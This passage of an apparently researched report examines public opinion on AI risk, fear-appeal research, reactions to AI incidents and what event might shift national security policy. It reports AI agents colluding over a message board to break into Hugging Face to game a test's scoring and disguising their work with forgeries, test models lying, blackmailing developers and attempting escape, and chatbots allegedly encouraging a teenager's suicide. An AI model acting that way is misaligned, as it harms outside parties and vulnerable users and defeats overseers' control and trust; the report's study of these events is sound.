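This was a very unusual audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were given the same statement in a 2023 poll. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both speaker and researcher. People answered soon after an hour's discussion with him, when some may have felt they ought to have been persuaded. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone was frightened, and they did not check whether the new opinions lasted or led to action.

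The Harvard and message-test results are compatible because the message test measured first reactions to a sentence or so in a sample weighted to resemble the country, while the people at Harvard had chosen to spend an hour on the subject. Warnings of extinction may do badly as slogans but still recruit people willing to hear the whole argument. A few determined recruits could matter more politically than the average reaction.

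### Fear with nothing to do

Health campaigners have long used "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger to persuade people to avoid it, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) argues that people's responses depend on two judgements: how serious the threat is and whether anything can be done about it. People who feel threatened try to control the danger if they know of an effective response, but try to control their fear if they see no way out. They may then distance themselves from the risk emotionally or deny it, according to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*.

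In a small experiment, Smalec and Klingle used frightening messages to urge people with bulimia to seek help. The messages worked very well when they also said that asking for help would be easy. When they said that asking would be difficult, people were less likely to seek help than those in the comparison group. Each comparison involved only 22 people, so the size of the difference is unreliable.

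The pooled evidence supports a milder version of Witte's theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that, across 248 samples with 27,372 participants, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. That puts the average person who saw the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work. Without that assurance, the effect fell to 0.21, but the messages still did not backfire on average.

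Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of assurance matters for intentions and behaviour, leaving out attitudes. Telling people that the action *works* was associated with a larger effect (0.35 compared with 0.18), but telling them that they are *able* to do it made no clear difference. Few experiments had tested reassurance about ability separately, so it may matter more than this result suggests. The two reviews share an author and many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

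Several other findings bear on warnings about AI.

- Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not help, though only 21 samples allowed a proper test.
- Fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they asked for a repeated one, such as exercising (0.43 compared with 0.21).
- Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was did not clearly change behaviour. Messages that also stressed people's personal risk did.
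- Written messages did at least as well as pictures and videos.

About four-fifths of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed concerned health, where individuals can do a lot to reduce their own risk. In the 11 that concerned the environment or society, the average effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for similar topics, perhaps because they included attitudes, which are easier to change. Similarly, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found no increase in tetanus vaccinations.

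Warnings of extinction by AI have most of the features that make fear appeals weak. They typically describe an extremely severe outcome and offer no action that would protect the reader. She can write to her senator, but she has little reason to think that one letter will help. She may therefore put the subject out of her mind even if she finds the argument convincing. That would explain why many people tell pollsters they are worried about extinction but very few treat it as a priority.

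People can usually do something about a concrete harm themselves. A family can agree on a password to defeat callers with cloned voices, and a father can delete a chatbot from his daughter's phone. But these actions may satisfy people without any change in the law. A father who has deleted the chatbot has less reason to go to a public meeting about it, just as the workers in the focus groups thought of retraining rather than regulation. Nobody can protect only their own family from extinction, so anyone frightened enough to act has to act politically. We can't tell from fear appeals research which of these effects is stronger, because most of it measures private behaviour.

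Campaigners could make a warning of extinction feel less hopeless by adding a specific request, such as asking people to call a named senator about a bill that is one vote short of passing. Researchers could separate the effect of the request from the effect of the danger by warning people about either extinction or job losses, adding the request to half of the warnings of each kind, and counting the calls.

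### From everyday harms to catastrophic ones

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about jobs and children to get laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks. A campaign over chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead a government to require independent audits and safety tests before a model's release, and to make companies legally liable for harm. Inspectors who check whether a model encourages self-harm could later check whether it helps people make weapons. The researchers compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually came together.

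They accept that this may not happen. Legislators could respond to a child's death with age limits or parental controls and consider the problem solved. Technology companies might also persuade people that the campaign is a moral panic. Much would depend on what the bill said, since a law that only made chatbots check their users' ages would not stop an adult from using AI to design a pathogen.

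## How has the public reacted to real AI incidents?

Legislators have responded to the deaths of young people who confided in chatbots, so far mostly with narrow rules. Other recent incidents include an attack by AI agents on a company, a week of technology failures, and violence against people connected with AI. Court filings and new laws have dates, so official responses are fairly easy to trace. Changes in opinion are harder to measure, because pollsters rarely ask the same question shortly before and after an incident.

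### The deaths of young chatbot users

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed a product that made children emotionally dependent on it and had failed to protect her son when he was in distress.

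Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Suicide usually has several causes, and a lawsuit gives one side's account of them. A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 she and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google, so no jury decided what part the chatbot had played in her son's death.

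Both families became campaigners. In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee, a few days after the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month. In November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's requires companies to respond when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's has similar rules, with extra reminders for children, and it lets injured users sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept minors from using many companion chatbots.

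In January 2025, about three months before Adam Raine died, state senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill that became the California law. Setzer's death was already well known, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. The lawsuit over Raine's death came in August, just before the final votes, and probably made the bill harder to oppose. The *Exxon Valdez* spill had a similar effect on oil liability law in 1989, when Congress already had most of the ideas it needed for a bill.

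The dispute has since grown beyond two families. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their complaints also cover delusions, dangerous medical advice and violence, so they concern adults as well. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

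Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy two days before the states sued OpenAI. Forty-two attorneys general objected to any sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, pending court approval. The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s but that the service will keep running, so adults will apparently still be able to use it. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but it could also have had other causes.

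It is much less clear that the deaths changed what people think of AI in general. YouGov (2025) asked Americans about AI's effects on society from 8 to 11 August 2025, two weeks before the Raines sued, and 32% expected them to be positive. When YouGov (2026) repeated the question at the start of April, 31% expected positive effects. In yearly surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI has also changed little, staying between 50% and 52% since 2023.

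Another series, from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), did show a large change. The share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of the increase came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. But the share expecting more harm also rose among those who had an opinion, from about 54% to 62%.

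The Raines' lawsuit falls inside that period, but worry about jobs is at least as good an explanation. Between the same two Quinnipiac polls, the share of people who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. A mother may also decide that chatbots are unsafe for her son without changing her mind about AI in hospitals or offices. Asking the same question about children and chatbots before and after August 2025 would have been a much better test.

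### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had told them to.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack on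 Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed a second check would disqualify them for not using the intended method. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. OpenAI first gave a simpler explanation, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

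Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it held back nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

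The news quickly reached national television. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported on 2 August that a model had gone "rogue". Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented". But a Sunday political programme mostly reaches people who already follow the news. Without a poll on how many Americans had heard of the break-in, any other figure is hard to interpret. If only one in five adults had heard of it, even a strong reaction among them would barely change a national average.

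The break-in was also hard to picture, because nobody was hurt and there was no footage of damage. It takes several sentences to explain why software would attack a company to pass a test, and a story about one model going rogue is easier to follow than one about 700 agents that misunderstood how a test was marked.

Critics who think the event was overdramatised have a reasonable case. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, some of which had no solution. The agents were trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of seeking money or power. Fewer than one in ten of the agents OpenAI launched used the message board.

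Other findings count against the critics. More than half of the agents that used the board joined the attack, and agents joined despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also learned to disguise what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts investigators checked contained successful forgeries, all of them small. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. The attack revealed a failure of safety controls that could happen again elsewhere, even if "rogue" is a vague word. In the older experiments on invented accidents, people worried most about that kind of failure, regardless of the number of deaths.

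Specialists treated the break-in as a warning. METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. On the forum LessWrong, where the report appears as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected to the terms OpenAI had set. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not offer it.

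OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

### Opinion before and after the break-in

Several pollsters asked Americans the same or nearly the same question before July and again in July or later. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question about harm and good. YouGov asked about the pace of AI in May for *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). It asked again from 25 to 27 July, within about two weeks of the attack, in a survey of 1,559 people (YouGov, 2026). Puck asked voters in April and July for the two biggest issues facing the country (*April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026; *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). YouGov's *Liberals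 are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from September 2026 with answers from 2023.

| Answer | Pollster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is advancing too fast | YouGov | 71% (May 2026) | 63% (late July 2026) |
| AI is one of the top two issues | Puck | 3% (April 2026) | 4% (July 2026) |
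| Concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

The fall from 71% to 63% is almost certainly not real. The three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, so the July figures apparently include people who weren't sure. Without them, July's 63% becomes 71% (63 ÷ 89), and the other two answers also match May's, at 27% and 2%. The break-in had no visible effect on answers to this question by the end of July, though many people had probably heard little about it by then.

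Puck's figures are too small to show a change, and some or all of its July interviews may predate the news. Quinnipiac's two-point fall is also well within sampling error. If the break-in frightened people, the fear did not make them think worse of AI's effect on their daily lives.

YouGov found rising concern about AI in the United States and Britain in September. It published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the same week. In the American survey, conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

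These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's because the questions were about different things. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may come to fear that AI could destroy humanity and still expect it to do her household more good than harm next year. A rogue agent is much more relevant to the first belief than to the second.

It is hard to tell what caused the rise. In mid-September, prominent people, many from the AI industry, warned about the dangers of AI, and some called for a slowdown. YouGov described its British article as a response to that week's warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also presented its poll as following warnings from industry figures. Any survey from late September therefore measures the combined effect of the break-in, the warnings, the coverage of both, and everything else since the previous survey.

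The comparison of liberals with conservatives has this problem in an extreme form, because it covers three years that included a presidential election, rapid growth in chatbot use and the lawsuits over children's deaths. The lack of any change among conservatives is still informative, because an event that frightened the whole country should have raised concern in both groups, as the attacks of 11 September did. The increase among liberals alone looks more like a change in political attitudes, perhaps because people had begun to associate the AI industry with a Republican administration.

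Other increases came too early for the break-in to explain them. The share of Americans who told Gallup (2026) that AI did more harm than good rose by eight points. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported this on 29 July, so Gallup had probably finished most or all of its interviews before the break-in became widely known. Semafor linked the rise to the spread of AI into businesses and classrooms. The large rise in Quinnipiac's polling had already happened by March.

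The break-in may still have affected opinion through the people who gave the warnings. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents", two months after the break-in, which was the most famous example of such agents. If the break-in alarmed some industry leaders, and they alarmed the public, it had a large indirect effect that a poll in late July could not have detected. After Sputnik, too, politicians and journalists became alarmed before most of the public did. To check this, a pollster would need to ask people in September what they had heard about, and compare those who knew only of the warnings with those who also knew of the break-in.

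Some reports also exaggerated how frightened people were. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reported that about two-thirds of respondents in the poll it covered saw a moderate risk, which people can believe in without being terrified.

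YouGov asked about fear more directly in its survey from the start of April, letting people choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". Repeating that question after the break-in would give the best available measure of whether it frightened people.

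### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Office workers lost their email and travellers slept in airports. The week's failures affected far more people than the break-in at Hugging Face did.

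Many people wondered whether AI was responsible for the outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports these statements and describes one indirect link. AI systems have become very good at finding software flaws, so organisations are rushing to install fixes, and a rushed fix can itself break something. The director of national intelligence said this was why the National Security Agency had an outage.

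Whether that outage counts as an AI incident depends on how indirect the AI's role can be. The OECD's definition includes harm that the use of an AI system causes indirectly, which could cover an outage that followed a rushed repair to a flaw that AI had found. Most people would probably blame whoever installed the repair rather than the AI.

The outages show that an event can cause people a lot of harm without becoming a clear story about AI. They had no culprit or single cause, and they gave people no obvious demand to make of legislators. Coverage may also have given some people the impression that AI caused the flight grounding, despite the official statements, much as mad cow disease may have turned some Europeans against genetically modified crops.

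No pollster seems to have published answers to the same question about AI from shortly before and shortly after the outages. It would be useful to ask people what they think grounded the flights, and compare how worried about AI those who blame it are with those who blame an ordinary network fault. Any difference might arise because people who already distrusted AI were quicker to blame it.

### Violence against people connected with AI

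In April 2026, two attacks led many commentators to write about a violent backlash against AI. On 6 April, somebody fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Four days later, a man threw a burning bottle of fuel at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

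The evidence about motive is strongest in the San Francisco case. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices shortly afterwards. Federal prosecutors alleged that he had threatened to burn the building down and was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and named executives and investors. If so, fear of AI was clearly part of his motive. His lawyers said he had been in a mental health crisis, which may also be true. A person who is very unwell can adopt a fear that many others hold, and that fear then explains the choice of target better than it explains the violence.

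The note is the main public evidence in the Indianapolis case. It suggests anger about a local building project, and the polls on data centres show that people can feel such anger without fearing AI itself. It would also be easy to leave a note to mislead investigators, though there is no sign that this happened here.

Two days after the fire, police arrested two people on suspicion of firing a gun near Altman's house, but did not announce any connection with AI at the time. Some accounts counted this as a third attack in the same campaign, which made the pattern look stronger than it was.

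Grouping the attacks together hides a difference in their apparent motives that matters for predicting public reactions. The San Francisco suspect allegedly feared a catastrophe that would kill everybody, while whoever shot at Gibson's house apparently wanted to stop one building. A council could block a building, but no company or city could rule out such a catastrophe on its own.

The attacks are very weak evidence of how the public feels. If 23% of American adults are scared of AI, that is roughly 60 million people, and only a handful did anything violent. Campaigners who want to pause AI development condemned the attack on Altman. They had practical as well as moral reasons, because violence makes it easier for opponents to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's fear. Puck's figures for April and July don't show that the attacks made AI a more or less pressing issue for the public.

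### Changes in opinion and changes in law

The table compares the four kinds of incident. Its entries on vividness are judgements, since nobody has asked people to rate these events.

| Incident | Harm | Vividness and coverage | Change in opinion of AI | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of young chatbot users, from 2024 | Deaths of named teenagers; the chatbots' role disputed | Very vivid; parents kept the cases in the news for two years | None clearly due to the deaths | Laws in at least two states, a Senate hearing, a federal inquiry, suits by nine states |
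| Attacks in April 2026 | Damage to two homes | Vivid; short bursts of coverage | None visible | Criminal investigations |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | One company's computers; no injuries | Strange but hard to picture; national coverage | None by late July; concern up in September, after other warnings | One state's lawsuit |
| Outages, November 2026 | Disruption for very many people | Felt directly, but with no clear link to AI | Not measured | Repairs, and statements that there was no sign of an attack |

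None of these incidents clearly changed Americans' general opinion of AI. The biggest jump in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. That followed a product launch, the release of ChatGPT. The later increases in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures came alongside growing worry about jobs. General opinion therefore seems to respond more to what people see AI doing at work and at school than to any single event, although September's rise in concern may be an exception.

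The chatbot deaths are the only incidents here that clearly helped to change the law. Supporters of a new law had advantages that had little to do with how many people were frightened. Each case had a victim whom nobody could blame, parents willing to testify and a company to sue. Padilla's bill was ready, and it required safeguards that most companies could add cheaply. It also affected relatively few people who might object, whereas a slowdown in AI development would threaten powerful companies and, by their account, the country's lead over China.

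State attorneys general can also sue under consumer protection law without waiting for a legislature or for public opinion. This helps explain why California could act over the break-in although few voters had named AI as a priority. Public feeling still matters because attorneys general usually have to win elections, but broad approval is enough. A settlement or verdict could force OpenAI to change how it tests its agents even without new legislation.

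The break-in may still change the law too. California's chatbot law came 20 months after Setzer's death and a year after his mother's lawsuit made the death widely known. If a law also came a year after the public heard of the break-in, it would arrive in the summer of 2027.

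## Which future AI event would frighten the public enough to change national security policy?

The laws and lawsuits that followed the chatbot deaths mostly treated AI as an unsafe product. National security policy covers other things, such as the powers and budgets of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and limits on who may develop a dangerous technology. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect governments to change these only after a warning shot. A few have tried to work out what kind of event would be enough.

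### Eight conditions for a warning shot

A 2026 framework lists eight conditions an event must meet to bring about effective action. The researchers who proposed it want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, so by "effective" they mean action that restrains that development.

- **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen, given what we know now.
- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
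- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
- **Sudden:** people experience it as a single moment, so they don't get used to it by degrees.
- **Unexpected:** it falls far enough outside what people thought possible that they can't dismiss it as bad luck.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development, not keener on it.
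- **Response available:** a workable policy already exists and has well-placed supporters.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the case for the second condition in more detail. Powerful hardware could spread too widely for governments to control, algorithms could keep improving, or a company could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments might not know when they had lost the ability to restrain AI, so a disaster could persuade them to act when it was already too late.

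The researchers graded several kinds of event on the first seven conditions and left out the eighth, which depends more on politics than on the event. A pandemic started with AI's help would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But the pathogen might show no sign that AI had helped to design it. The best evidence could be a chatbot company's records, which the company might have deleted or prefer to hide. A careful attacker would also spread the work across several accounts and models. The pandemic might produce little backlash against AI, because doctors would use AI to fight it and the public would probably want them to use it more. A government busy with a pandemic would also have less time for AI policy, while AI companies might carry on much as before.

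Military uses of AI are less likely to frighten the public enough to change policy. The American armed forces already use AI to help select targets, and an estimated 80,000 personnel use the main system, so the people allowed to see a shift to machine-run command would regard it as another upgrade. Footage of an armed robot confronting a crowd would be much more shocking, but people might blame the police force or the robot's manufacturer. The public may also welcome military robots that take casualties in place of soldiers. AI-written software that let one drone defeat ten could alarm generals, but they would most likely respond by ordering it for their own forces.

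It is unclear whether an AI attack on infrastructure would frighten the public enough to change national security policy. An attack that cuts off an essential service is visceral almost by definition, and investigators can sometimes detect AI's part in it. After hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the changes to the code was a clear sign of AI agents. But investigators had not confirmed any role for AI in the cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. Experts have also warned about such attacks for years, so another one might surprise nobody, and companies would argue that the best defence against AI hackers is more AI.

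The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should act now. That conclusion depends partly on their definition of success. After Sputnik, the United States responded to a Soviet rocket by building more rockets. That was a mobilisation by any ordinary definition, but it would fail the backlash condition. Similarly, an AI event could frighten the country and lead Congress to spend heavily on military AI. This section asks the narrower question of what would change national security policy, so backlash matters only to the direction of the change.

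### Scoring the eight harms

The eight harms at the start of the report, from a child's death to human extinction, can be compared in a similar way. The scores below run from 0 (absent or weak) to 2 (strong). They are illustrative judgements, and another person could reasonably change many of them by a point. "Nation" means most people in the country could feel exposed to the same danger.

| Harm | Dread | Unknown risk | Vividness | Suddenness | Visible link to AI | Nation | Total |
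|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on infrastructure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Agents outside control | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Extinction (as a forecast) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Child's death after chatbot use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Job loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Sexual deepfake | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
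| Voice-cloning fraud | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

- **Attack on infrastructure.** Imagine a power cut across several states that lasts for days in winter. Some people would die, but power cuts are familiar, so dread and unknown risk get 1 each. Everyone affected would notice at once and remember it, and everyone else relies on a similar grid. Investigators might or might not find signs of AI.
- **Engineered pandemic.** It could kill very many people through something invisible and new, and footage of hospitals would be hard to forget. It would spread over weeks and threaten everybody, but nothing about the illness would point to AI.
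- **Agents outside control.** Suppose agents spread through company networks and nobody can shut them down for a week. Few people would be hurt, but even experts might not understand why it happened. The idea is easier to picture than the break-in at Hugging Face, though there would still be little to film. The full story would come out gradually, AI would obviously be responsible, and the public might see it as mainly a problem for companies.
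- **Extinction.** The outcome is as dreadful and as poorly understood as any could be, and it would affect everyone. But a forecast offers no footage and no particular day on which anything happens.
- **Child's death after chatbot use.** The death is fatal and frightening to parents, but it doesn't suggest mass casualties, and researchers are still unsure how chatbots affect vulnerable teenagers. There is a face, a family and a transcript. The death is sudden, although the public may learn of it months later through a lawsuit. Most adults would not feel in danger themselves.
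- **Job loss.** People have little control over it and can't tell how far it will go, but it rarely kills. An empty desk is only moderately vivid. The losses accumulate slowly, most people readily blame AI for them, and the threat is to the country's livelihood more than its safety.
- **Sexual deepfake.** It is humiliating without being deadly, and people understand well enough what has happened. The image itself makes the harm vivid and shows that software was involved. One school may learn of it in a day, but the country sees a steady run of separate cases.
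- **Voice-cloning fraud.** The victim loses money, may not know that the voice was synthetic, and is one of many whose cases never make the news. A familiar voice begging for help is easy to imagine, which earns 1 for vividness.

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, and changing just one of them reorders the list.

| Harm | Equal weights | Link to AI counted twice | Nation left out |
|---|---|---|---|
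| Attack on infrastructure | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Engineered pandemic | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Agents outside control | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Extinction (as a forecast) | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Child's death after chatbot use | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Job loss | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Sexual deepfake | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Counting the link to AI twice moves the pandemic from joint first to joint fourth, level with a child's death. Leaving out the threat to the nation instead puts the child's death in a tie for first with three potential national disasters.

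Adding up scores also assumes that a high score in one column can make up for a zero in another, which is doubtful. A pandemic that nobody connects with AI could transform health policy and leave AI policy unchanged, however much people dreaded it. Only infrastructure attacks and uncontrolled agents have no zeros. An event that combined them, such as agents that nobody could stop cutting off power to several states, would be more alarming than either. Taking the higher of the two scores in each column would give it a total of 11 out of 12.

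### Personal tragedies and shared danger

Four of the eight harms have the top score for vividness, but two of them, chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes, score zero for national threat. People can picture these two harms because they have identifiable victims. The obvious remedies are laws that address the victims' situation by requiring age checks, making companies remove images or letting families sue, and few voters would see a reason to involve the Pentagon. An attack on infrastructure or a pandemic makes millions of people feel exposed to the same danger at once, and security agencies are responsible for protecting them.

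On this account, vividness gets attention, but a security mobilisation also requires collective vulnerability. The anthrax letters of 2001 fit this pattern because anybody could receive one. The ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 also fits. It hurt nobody and never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped supplying fuel to much of the American Southeast, and panicked drivers queued to fill up. Within weeks the federal government imposed its first mandatory cybersecurity rules on pipeline companies. By contrast, a 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours and made little impression on most people abroad.

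National security policy can also change without a single frightening event. Drug overdoses kill people one at a time, mostly in private, but in February 2025 the United States designated several drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or face a ban, on national security grounds. In both cases politicians could point to a foreign adversary, whose involvement seems able to turn a danger to individuals into a matter of security. If several American teenagers died after talking to a Chinese chatbot, Congress might respond quite differently than it has to deaths linked to American chatbots.

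COVID-19 is the main example of a threat to everybody that led to little lasting preparation. Collective vulnerability therefore makes a security response more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and an enemy can sometimes prompt a response without it. The response may also protect only what was attacked. After the Colonial attack, new rules required pipeline operators to protect their computers. An AI attack on the power grid could similarly lead to a better-protected grid and no new limits on AI.

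### The case that no event will be enough

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls it a myth that a warning shot will rescue the cause of AI safety. She considers it callous to hope for a disaster and doubts that one would work. In her hypothetical example, an AI that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some commentators have started a debate about end-of-life care.

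Elmore thinks people recognise a warning only if they already have a picture of the danger. For her the warning was ChatGPT. She had followed arguments about whether machines could ever master language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she concluded that AI smarter than humans would arrive in her lifetime, and she changed careers within months. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a similar experience, in which someone who had read about the subject for years and found the arguments convincing first felt the danger was real after the Hugging Face break-in.

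Both people were already interested, so their cases can't show that preparation is necessary. The reaction to ChatGPT suggests it may not be, since public concern rose sharply in 2023 even though very few Americans had a theory of AI risk in 2022. Elmore's argument is stronger as a claim about action, because most of the newly concerned people did nothing she would count as a response. As a campaigner, she also has a professional reason to think that years of campaigning are indispensable.

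Habituation is a second reason for doubt. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that AI systems in tests have lied to their developers, tried to blackmail them and attempted to escape, all of which would once have sounded shocking. The public largely showed little concern, partly because each case happened in an artificial test and did no damage. Each later attempt may be slightly more competent but slightly less newsworthy. The supplement calls this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose 2022 claim that a chatbot was sentient was widely ridiculed. Someone raises the alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the subject then seems silly even when the evidence improves.

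Research on climate change offers some evidence that people habituate to gradual change. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people judged the impact of climate change to be greater when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed the rise in temperature. If people do adjust to a trend more easily than to a loss, a yearly report on whether any AI had escaped its developer's control might alarm them more than a steady stream of test results. But American concern about AI rose on several measures in 2026 even as stories of misbehaving systems increased, so people have not simply become numb.

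People may also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. The supplement argues that an AI capable of killing everybody would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. If terrorists attacked with an AI-designed germ, AI companies could blame the terrorists and say that the country urgently needed better AI to defend itself. Risky experiments on viruses continued after COVID-19. After 11 September, officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to argue for war, though Iraq had little to do with them. The supplement treats this as a grim reason for hope, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

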